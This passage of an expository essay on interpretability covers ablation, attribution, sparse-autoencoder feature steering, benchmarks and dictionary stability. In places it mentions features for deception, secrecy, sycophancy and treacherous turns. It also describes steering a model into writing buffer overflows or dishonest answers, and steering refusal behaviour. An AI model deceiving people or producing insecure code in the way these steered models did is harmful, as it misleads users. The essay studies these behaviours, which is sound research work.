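Ablation avoids some of these problems. Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature to zero at one token, run the rest of the model and measure how the prediction changes. By the formula above, this subtracts $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so the edit is no larger than the feature's own activation. Ablation tests whether the feature's actual activity affected this answer, rather than what the feature can do when forced to 5×.

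To measure the effect of removing a feature, researchers choose two possible next tokens and compare their logits, the scores a model gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities. If removing the feature reduces the correct token's lead over the alternative, the feature supported the correct answer. Testing every feature this way is slow, because each active feature at each token requires another run of the model.

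Attribution is a faster estimate. Let $L$ be the difference between the two logits. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, describes how $L$ responds to a very small change in each number of the middle-layer activation vector. The attribution of feature $i$ at a token is

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\nabla L \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

The product in brackets is the effect on $L$ of a small step along the feature's direction. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much $L$ would fall if the feature were off. One gradient calculation gives estimates for all the features, so the researchers often used attribution to decide which ones to ablate. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the step, so it is less accurate when the remaining layers respond nonlinearly.

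The formula also explains why a very active feature may contribute less to the answer than a less active one. Suppose one feature has an activation of 8 and each unit raises $L$ by 0.05. Its attribution is 0.4. Another feature has an activation of 2, but each unit raises $L$ by 0.6, so its attribution is 1.2, three times as large.

### Active features and influential ones

In one of Templeton and colleagues' examples, Sonnet had to complete a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". They compared the logits for "sad" and "happy". By both attribution and ablation, the two most important features were the one for wanting to be alone and another for sadness. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) later studied internal representations of emotions at greater length in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

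The ranking by average activation was different. Several features responded strongly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever followed it. After the researchers set those aside, the feature for wanting to be alone still came first, but the next two were nearly lexical, responding to "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and to the word "alone". For this example, a list of the most active features would have overstated the importance of particular words, because the features that did most to produce "sad" were abstract.

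In the other example, Sonnet needed several facts to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The researchers compared the correct answer, Sacramento, with Albany. Using ablation, they picked out features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. A person might use the same facts to work out the answer.

Some of these features would have been hard to find from activation alone. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which also responds to local telephone numbers, 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions.

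Templeton and colleagues also asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Because the set of important features changed with the question, it is less likely that ablation simply picks out anything associated with Bryant.

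They then compared the measures for all the active features in the John and Sacramento examples. Attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effect, but activation had a correlation of only 0.12, so a feature's strength hardly predicted its importance on these prompts. Squaring the correlations shows that, in a simple linear fit, attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in ablation effects and activation for a little over 1%.

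The inner-conflict feature's activity before the false answer is also weak evidence that it helped produce that answer. Researchers could test this directly with an ablation or an attribution.

Attribution has also linked an abstract feature to a refusal. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine and examined its prediction of "cannot" after the word "I". The feature with the highest attribution was a general harm feature, which responds to texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This suggests that Sonnet's refusal depended partly on a broad category of harm.

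If two features carry the same information, ablating either may change little because the other remains, so both will look unimportant. The results also depend on which alternative token is used for comparison. With some alternatives to "Sacramento", the researchers found less relevant features, broadly related to trivia questions or places, which may have led Sonnet to name a city at all.

Templeton and colleagues call the Sacramento example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the words of the input or the upcoming output, not interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. If so, an abstract feature could contribute to the answer without appearing in any of their three dictionaries.

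## How much steering proves beside simpler methods

Clamping a Sonnet feature often changes the output in a way that matches the feature's label. Researchers can get similar effects by using vectors made without a sparse autoencoder, training small changes to a model's weights, or asking the model for what they want. The more ways there are to produce a behaviour, the less a successful clamp shows that the feature is the model's own concept.

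### Vectors from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind. They took seven features that had already steered Sonnet successfully and that they could find quickly from one or two prompts. For each feature, they averaged the middle-layer activations at the last token of prompts with the concept and subtracted the same average for prompts without it. They then added multiples of this difference to Sonnet's activations, adjusting the strength by hand. They raised it when nothing changed and lowered it when the output became nonsense.

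The simple vectors steered about as well as the features in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the features steered usefully. In a few case studies, the researchers also looked at the texts that most strongly matched such vectors, but could not tell from those texts what any of the vectors stood for.

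The choice of cases favours the features, because feature steering had worked in all seven and the simple vectors could at best match it. A balanced comparison would include concepts for which feature steering had failed.

One or two examples are also very few for this method. Suppose that the activation vectors for a buggy and a clean program differ by a bug direction of length 1, plus incidental differences of length 3 that have nothing to do with bugs. If the incidental differences are independent, averaging over $n$ pairs of programs shrinks them to about $3/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the true bug direction is then about

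$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/n}}$$

The value rises from 0.32 with one pair to 0.43 with two and 0.96 with a hundred. The code-error vector may therefore have failed because there were too few examples rather than because the feature has any special status.

Templeton and colleagues also expect that, with more examples, vectors made without a dictionary may steer as well as features or better. They think a dictionary is useful mainly because it offers concepts nobody thought to look for. It also only has to be trained once, after which a prompt or two is usually enough to find a feature, whereas every new vector needs its own set of examples.

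### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests steering methods on hundreds of concepts. The model receives an ordinary instruction, and the method has to make it bring a given concept into its answer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the scoring. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

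$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{fluency} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{concept}}$$

An answer that ignores the concept scores 0 overall, even if it is fluent and helpful. One that gets 1 for the concept and 2 for everything else scores 1.5.

The table gives average scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B and includes later results from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, LoReFT trains an edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1 learns a single vector for each concept. The difference of means is the method Templeton and colleagues used, but with a labelled dataset for each concept.

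| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The same features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original AxBench results, the difference of means beat the features at both layers, though only narrowly at layer 31. That fits the reservation about Anthropic's small comparison. Prompting beat every other method by a wide margin.

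A feature can rank low on AxBench and still be one of the model's own concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train models to follow prompts, which gives prompting an advantage that isn't evidence about activations. LoRA also steers well, but nobody thinks its trained weights are a concept the model already had. AxBench measures how well an intervention steers, but not whether it uses something the model itself uses.

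A wrong label can also make a good feature look useless. AxBench pairs each concept with the feature that carries its label. These labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection, and were written by language models. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to statistics of any kind, amplifying it will not produce text about baseball.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues blame the poor AxBench results mainly on the choice of features. Researchers usually pick a feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts need not resemble what the feature makes the model write. They therefore distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the output.

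To tell them apart, they listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most directly promotes, a technique known as the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature. They then took the listed token that now ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

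$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in $P$ compared with the unsteered model.

One example, a feature for the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

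The "school" result resembles the problem with the clamped code-error feature, which made Sonnet print a traceback. Forcing a feature on can make the model produce whatever usually follows the thing the feature detects. So an output that differs from the label doesn't refute it, as long as the output naturally follows what the label describes.

Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the Gemma models tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Those in between scored low on both.

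Filtering by output score explains only part of the improvement in the table. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold gain over the original AxBench figures, but at layer 31 their rerun had already raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387 without any filter, and filtering then added only about a fifth. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because it sampled different instructions or because the judge model was unstable. At layer 20, filtering helped more, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546, about 87% of ReFT-r1's. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for the other methods cover all the concepts.

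The filter has a more serious limitation for abstract features, because it favors features that promote particular words. Sonnet's unsafe-code feature made the model reserve one byte too few. No short list of tokens describes that effect, so such a feature could easily get a low output score. The Sonnet dictionaries also come from the middle of the model, where features in Gemma scored low on both measures. Choosing features this way makes steering more effective, but it probably excludes the features that are most interesting here.

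### Better labels for the same features

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag whenever this share passed a threshold. After discarding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

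On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. They came close to prompting on the concept rating alone. Leaving out the output score made the results only modestly worse. A feature whose activity matches a human tag therefore often pushes the model towards the same topic. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, because a feature can correlate with a topic without affecting the output.

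The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that input features steer badly. Arad and colleagues' input score is high when a feature responds to the same tokens it promotes, as a feature for one word may do. Jørgensen and Hansen measured activity across a whole post, which favours features for topics.

Their result is good evidence that the texts that activate a feature and the effects of steering with it can agree. They checked it on four forums and a layer they had not used to tune the method. But it covers only the best-matching features, at a strength chosen separately for each. The tags are also mostly topics, so a feature can pass by making the model mention baseball, for example. Passing is little evidence of whether a feature for deception makes a model deceive, and the earlier experiments with features labelled as deception gave mixed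 results.

### Side effects

A few months after the original study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how precisely features steer Sonnet, using the same sets of multiple-choice questions for 29 features related to social bias and political views. Steering settings between −5 and 5 had little effect on Sonnet's general knowledge, but outside that range accuracy fell sharply for all 29 features. If these settings are on the same scale as the earlier clamps, the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10× and the hatred feature at 20× were well outside that range.

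When steered between −5 and 5, many features had the effects their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views across that range made anti-abortion answers 50% more common, and raising one for left-wing ideologies made them 47% less common. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of one test.

Other effects were harder to predict. Raising the feature for gender bias awareness increased the gender bias score by 10%, although awareness might be expected to reduce it. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, even though discussions of age bias do not necessarily activate the feature. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%.

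The labels may still be correct despite these effects. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often occur together in political writing, so a model that represents the first accurately may still infer the second. But the results show that the predicted effect is only part of a feature's influence, and a researcher who tested the anti-abortion feature only on abortion questions would think it more specific than it is. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the output to match the contexts that activate it. Prompts had comparable side effects in preliminary tests, so the problem is not unique to features.

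Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a feature to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. The model also refused more harmless requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. It refused none of the questions in those tests, so refusals did not cause the drop. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for research but less so in a product.

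### Concept vectors learned from labelled prompts

Researchers who already know which concept they want to steer can do so without a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) did this for hundreds of concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Their vectors steered both language models and vision-language models, which also accept images. Vectors learned from English prompts worked in other languages. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, and on some tasks steering improved performance more than prompting did.

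An earlier version of the study, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), explains how the method works:

1. Researchers collect prompts with and without the concept. As few as 64 can be enough.
2. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor $f$ to recognise the concept from the activation vector at the last token.
3. They calculate the gradient of $f$ at each of the $n$ training vectors $x_i$, which points in the direction that would change the prediction fastest. They combine the gradients into a matrix:

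$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

4. They retrain the predictor with $M$ as its measure of distance, so that it attends more to the directions that mattered, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
5. The top eigenvector of $M$, the direction along which the predictions change most overall, becomes the concept vector for that layer.

The method steers by adding a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations at every token. The concepts included programming languages, scientific subjects and Shakespearean English. Adding the vectors for dishonesty and Shakespearean English produced dishonest answers in Shakespearean style.

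The nonlinear step is not always important for detecting a concept. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up answers, the best combination of layers in Llama 3.1 8B was right 93.8% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression, combined over layers in the same way, reached 93.5%. GPT-4o, judging the answers directly, reached 65.2%.

MIT News quotes Radhakrishnan as saying that language models "have these concepts in them", though they do not actively expose all of them. The transfer between languages supports this, since a vector that merely promoted English words should not work on a Chinese prompt. But the researchers chose the concepts and trained the predictor to find them. Although later layers respond suitably to the resulting direction, success here, as with any probe, does not show that the model normally uses that direction as a unit or divides up the world as the labels do.

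The same limit applies to sparse autoencoder features, although nobody chooses their concepts in advance. If a learned feature and a vector computed from labelled prompts both steer the model towards insecure code, steering alone can't show which, if either, is the model's own concept.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

The problem would remain even with perfect steering. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector at a single layer, because large sets of different vectors have indistinguishable effects. In the simplest case, the rest of the model computes its output from $W\mathbf{x}$, where $W$ is a matrix, and ignores some direction $\mathbf{n}$, so that $W\mathbf{n} = 0$. Then

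$$W(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{n}) = W(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v})$$

Steering with $\mathbf{v}$ gives exactly the same output as steering with $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{n}$, even if $\mathbf{n}$ is long and the two steering vectors point in quite different directions.

jacob g w, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already found several steering vectors in one model that produced very similar behaviour. Dictionaries have a milder form of the problem because of feature splitting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions closely match a probe's tend to steer about equally well. It also found that the features with the best statistical match to a behaviour were not the best ones for steering. A feature that steers well may therefore have neighbours that would have done as well or better.

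### One vector for four behaviours

Conversely, Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one vector can produce several behaviours. Hewitt trained a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3, \alpha_4$ so that adding $\alpha_i\mathbf{v}$ steers a language model for only the $i$th of four tasks, one of which is writing responses with a negative tone.

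In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two steering vectors, each of which worked well for its own task. When Hewitt added them, the model did neither task and instead did an unrelated third one.

The results contradict two assumptions that Hewitt quotes from a 2024 update by Chris Olah of Anthropic. One is that the length of a vector along a feature's direction represents the feature's intensity, or the model's confidence that the feature is present. The other is that the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together.

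A few ReLU units are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a later layer receives strength $s$ along some direction and computes

$$g(s) = \text{ReLU}(s-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) + \text{ReLU}(s-3)$$

The result is 1 when $s$ is 2 and 0 when $s$ is 0, 1, 3 or 4, so this part of the network responds only to strengths around 2. A copy with thresholds 3, 4 and 5 would respond only to strengths around 4. If the two are connected to different behaviours, the same direction triggers one behaviour at strength 2 and the other at strength 4.

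The second experiment uses three units. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths along two directions, $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ responds when only the first direction is present, $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$ responds when only the second is, and both are zero when $a$ and $b$ are equal. A third unit, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, outputs zero when either direction is present alone at strength 1 but responds when both are. These units are invented, and Hewitt's result does not depend on real models containing them. They show only that a direction's effect on the layers that read it can depend on what else is present.

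Sonnet wrote a buffer overflow when the unsafe-code feature was clamped to 5×. If a direction can mean different things at different strengths, as the first experiment suggests, this result might not apply at 0.5×, the feature's strength in ordinary use. The second experiment raises a doubt about interpreting features one at a time, because many are active at once on a typical Sonnet token, and the sum of their vectors could have effects that none of their labels suggest.

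### What defenders of linear features can answer

Hewitt's vectors are unusual in that they were trained to have exactly these properties. A space with thousands of dimensions has a vast number of directions, and some may have strange effects even if the ones the model normally uses behave simply. Hewitt expected this objection and sees no reason to call vectors from sparse autoencoders more natural. Hewitt argues that vectors trained for steering work better, and that critics who rely on naturalness should define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

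A direction could be defined as natural if the model's activations vary along it on ordinary text, the inputs that activate it fit its label, and removing it at normal strength changes the output as the label predicts. Sonnet's feature for wanting to be alone nearly meets this definition, judging by its activating texts and ablation result. Hewitt selected the four-task vector for its effects on the output, so it may not correspond to anything in ordinary text. This definition would not show that natural directions are linear, but researchers could use it to pick directions and then test whether they behave consistently.

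Some evidence suggests that these assumptions often hold. Many of the bias features in Sonnet had effects that grew steadily between −5 and 5, which fits the intensity assumption. The combination of dishonesty and Shakespearean English fits the assumption about addition. Hewitt accepts that additive steering often works and that some directions may still be linear despite the counterexamples. The disagreement is over whether researchers can rely on this without checking each case.

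Another answer is that strong steering produces unnatural activations. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a forum post, describes steering by the angle it turns an activation vector and the length of the result. Suppose an activation vector has length 10 and a steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding 10 units turns the activation by 45° and stretches it to about 14. Adding 30 turns it by 72° and stretches it to about 32. Hewitt's four strengths therefore changed the activation's overall direction and length as well as the amount of one feature, and a model's reaction to an unnatural vector may be weak evidence of how it represents concepts in ordinary text.

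This reply also weakens the case for features, because a defender who dismisses Hewitt's results as unnatural can't then accept clamping a feature at 5× as proof of what the feature means.

Defenders can also separate how a model stores concepts from how it responds to them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the claim that activations contain features as a sum of directions from the claim that a linear calculation can read those features back out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* formalises linear representation in two ways and proves that one is connected to probing and the other to steering. Hewitt's experiments concern steering, so a concept could still occupy a fixed direction that a probe can read, even if later layers respond to that direction in complicated ways. This defence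 preserves the idea of linear storage but gives up the inference from "steering with this vector causes the behaviour" to "this vector means the behaviour".

The remaining evidence is the match between the texts that activate a feature and the effects of clamping it. For the code-error feature, this match is somewhat informative because nobody trained the feature to make Sonnet predict a traceback, whereas a vector trained to produce tracebacks would pass the clamping test by design. However, a neighbouring direction could still fit the evidence equally well.

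## Whether each feature is one real unit of the model

Steering also doesn't show whether Sonnet represents errors in code as a single unit. The "error" feature may be a unit that the model's later layers use as a whole, or a grouping produced by one autoencoder's size and random starting weights. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes. A simple check is to train another autoencoder on the same model, since a unit that belongs to the model should appear again.

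### San Francisco in three dictionaries

All three Sonnet dictionaries describe the same layer, so researchers can compare how they represent a subject. San Francisco has one feature in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. This is called feature splitting, and it happens because the larger dictionaries have more features available to describe the same model.

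Splitting reduces the reconstruction error. A single San Francisco feature adds the same direction whether a text is about the city's hills or its housing costs, so other features have to represent the difference. A larger dictionary can give each topic its own feature and reconstruct the vector more accurately with fewer active features. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described the number of features as a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers see a model. On that view, one San Francisco feature and eleven are both correct descriptions at different resolutions.

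The choice of dictionary size matters little for a city feature but much more for an abstract one, because calling a feature abstract is a claim about how much it covers. The code-error and unsafe-code features both come from the 1M dictionary, and the published tests of their range do not show whether each has one counterpart in the 34M dictionary or a dozen. The map of features near inner conflict, which draws on all three dictionaries, includes separate features for legal conflict, trade-offs, reluctance and guilt. A researcher who had started with a larger dictionary might have found only features as narrow as these.

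### Why a broad feature can go silent

Feature absorption is a related problem and one cause of the misses described earlier. A narrower feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, and the broad feature doesn't activate on them. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, give the example of a feature for tennis and another for tennis rackets. Every picture that activates the racket feature should also activate the tennis feature. With absorption, the racket feature's direction already includes the tennis part, and the tennis feature stays off.

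The sparsity penalty encourages this, as a small invented example shows. Suppose an ordinary programming error gives the vector $(1, 0)$. A memory bug is also an error, but it adds something of its own and gives $(1, 1)$. Two dictionaries can rebuild both vectors exactly:

| Features in the dictionary | Active on an ordinary error | Active on a memory bug | Total activation on the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
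| "error" (1, 0) and "memory" (0, 1) | error at 1 | error at 1, memory at 1 | 2 |
| "error" (1, 0) and "memory bug" (0.71, 0.71) | error at 1 | memory bug at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training leads to the second dictionary because its total is lower. Training a TopK autoencoder would too, since the second dictionary uses one active feature instead of two. The encoder can keep the error feature off by giving it the pattern $(1, -1)$, whose dot product is 1 with $(1, 0)$ and 0 with $(1, 1)$. The memory bug's vector still contains the full error component, so a probe for that component would detect it even though the error feature stays off.

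Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the broad feature stays on but weakens as the narrow one gets stronger. They measure the hard form by how often the broad feature is active when the narrow one is, and the soft form by whether the two strengths rise together. In dictionaries trained on visual data, they found a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically damaged those hierarchies. The soft form is a problem for anyone who discards weak activations to improve specificity, because some of them may come from clear cases that a narrower feature has mostly taken over.

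### An error feature that comes and goes

Splitting and absorption can each change whether a feature seems to span several domains. Suppose three researchers, each with a different dictionary, look for a general error feature in the same model. They test the same four inputs and record which feature responds.

| Input | Small dictionary | Dictionary with splitting | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
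| undefined variable in Python | error | code error | error |
| buffer overflow in C | error | code error | memory bug |
| wrong total in a sum | error | arithmetic slip | error |
| false date in a biography | error | factual error | error |

Three researchers using different dictionaries for the same model can each describe their own dictionary accurately and still reach different conclusions. The first reports an abstract error feature that covers code, arithmetic and prose. The second finds three features that look unrelated and concludes that the model has no general representation of errors. The third finds a general feature that is unexpectedly inactive on some errors and may decide that its label is wrong.

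A small dictionary can also produce a broad feature by merging separate directions. Suppose code errors lie along $(1, 0)$ and factual errors along $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the dictionary has only one feature for both. The best single direction is midway between them, about $(0.89, 0.45)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. The feature responds equally to both kinds of error, and the reconstruction loses only a fifth of each vector's squared length. Two features would reconstruct both vectors exactly, and the cross-domain feature would disappear.

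The merged feature may still be a real unit of the model, however. Each of the two vectors is also 0.89 of the midway direction plus or minus 0.45 of a direction at right angles to it. In this description, the model has one component for error in general and a second for the kind of error. The two descriptions are equally accurate, so researchers can't choose between them from the vectors alone. They would have to test whether any later layer responds to the shared component by itself. For example, they could remove the second component and check whether the model still treats the input as wrong.

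### How far dictionaries agree

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can still differ because training starts from random weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies that found this instability. In one of them, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only around 30% of them. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind used for Sonnet, agreed with one another more than TopK autoencoders did.

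An overlap of only 30% casts doubt on the idea that each feature is a real part of the model, but it doesn't prove that the other 70% are arbitrary. If a model had about 437,000 real features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, two runs would also share about 30%, even though every feature in both was real. Low agreement could mean that some features aren't real parts of the model or that the dictionaries are incomplete, and Sonnet's dictionaries are certainly incomplete.

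In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for incompleteness. They assume that a model's vector is an exact sum of directions, one for each of $M$ "atomic" features, with at most $K$ features active at once. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough to explore every combination of features, this description is essentially the only efficient one. Any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features that describes every input exactly must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

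They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for it. The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree standing alone, which takes "sidewalktree" and another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. Similarly, a dictionary with only a merged feature for "error in Python" would represent correct Python and errors in C poorly.

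Under their theory, a dictionary too small to hold every atom should recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

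They also found that splitting can reverse. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), dictionaries of 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered every level best. Some broad features got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at larger sizes. If Sonnet behaved the same way, a still larger dictionary might contain both a general San Francisco feature and the eleven narrower ones.

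These results are encouraging for the code-error feature, because programming errors are common and the theory predicts that common features are stable. They are less encouraging for the treacherous-turn feature, because treacherous turns are much rarer in text. The hierarchies also involve categories with fairly clear members, so they don't show that a broad feature for deceit would also recur. Even a feature that every dictionary recovers might reflect a regularity in the text rather than a unit the model uses, since Heap and colleagues found describable features in networks with random weights.

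### Concepts that lie on a curve

The atomic theory assumes that each concept has one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that do not seem to fit this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for days of the week lie roughly in a circle, and those for colours form a curved surface on which similar colours are close together. These shapes are called manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activations from one value of a concept to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, its answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model writes.

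A sparse autoencoder can describe a curve with a small group of features that together reach every point, or it can "tile" the curve with many features that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders do some of both, which they call dilution. Some stretches have more features than they need, and others have several features that overlap.

For example, suppose a model places the hours of a clock on a circle of radius 1, with twelve o'clock at $(0, 1)$ and three o'clock at $(1, 0)$. Four features pointing up, right, down and left can reconstruct every hour, with at most two active at a time. The same four features turned by 20 degrees would also work, as would twelve features, one for each hour. Two training runs could therefore produce dictionaries that share no directions but reconstruct the same circle perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason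 dictionaries differ.

They also suggest it makes steering with a single feature unreliable. Adding the three o'clock direction at strength 5 to the vector for twelve gives $(5, 1)$, about five times as far from the centre as any real hour. To turn twelve into three, researchers would need to move the vector around the circle by reducing one feature while increasing another.

Abstract properties could well have shapes of this kind. A dilemma can involve anything from mild reluctance to torment, and a bug can be harmless or catastrophic. Bhalla and colleagues tested concepts such as age, temperature and colour, so applying their result to inner conflict is a guess. If the guess is right, Sonnet's inner-conflict feature is one patch of a larger surface, and the neighbouring features for guilt and reluctance are other patches. No single feature would then be "the" inner-conflict feature.

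Finding such a group requires more than a list of features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues look for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Costa and Tolooshams combine direction and use in one measure of how much features $i$ and $j$ interact:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but are never active together, $I_{ij}$ is zero. One would expect this of features that divide a subject between them, while features that are often active together probably describe different aspects of the same input. Bhalla and colleagues caution that many features have mixed roles, which makes reassembling a concept afterwards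 unreliable, but they know of no better option at present.

### The same features in other models

If errors are a natural category, other models should represent them too. Anthropic reported in 2023 that the features it had learned from small models were largely shared between them. More recently, while studying emergent misalignment, Vetter and colleagues found features for jailbreaks and sarcasm in four open models, and these resemble those OpenAI had found in GPT-4o. Costa and Tolooshams cite evidence that even the pattern of overlaps between features can transfer from one model to another.

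Goh and colleagues compare the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP with a neuron found earlier in the human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name. Other neurons in CLIP resemble ones that researchers have recorded in epilepsy patients, including neurons for emotions, animals and famous people. Brains and image models have very different designs and learn in different ways, so the resemblance is hard to attribute to a quirk of one training method.

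In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. Their main evidence was that the larger models are, the more closely they match in which inputs they represent as similar. Convergence is also plausible for code errors, because any model that predicts what a program will print has to account for whether the program fails.

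Agreement about similarity doesn't show that two models share features. Both can place San Francisco's bridge near its bay without having any feature in common, and the same arrangement of vectors is compatible with one San Francisco feature or eleven. Models also train on much of the same web text, written by people who already have the words "error" and "betrayal". A category that appears in every model may therefore come from the way people write, in which case its universality is evidence about language as much as about the world.

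Similar labels are even weaker evidence. Features labelled "deception" in two different models may respond to different things, as the problems with such features in Llama and Gemma suggest. A better comparison would run the same minimal pairs through both models and check whether the two features respond to the same member of each pair.

### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties because the model's own training determines them, so they don't change when a researcher picks another dictionary size or random start. The usual objection is that people can't interpret them. When Bricken and colleagues had the neurons of their one-layer model rated on a scale up to 14, the median score was 0. Cammarata explains that a 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that Sonnet's features were more interpretable than its neurons.

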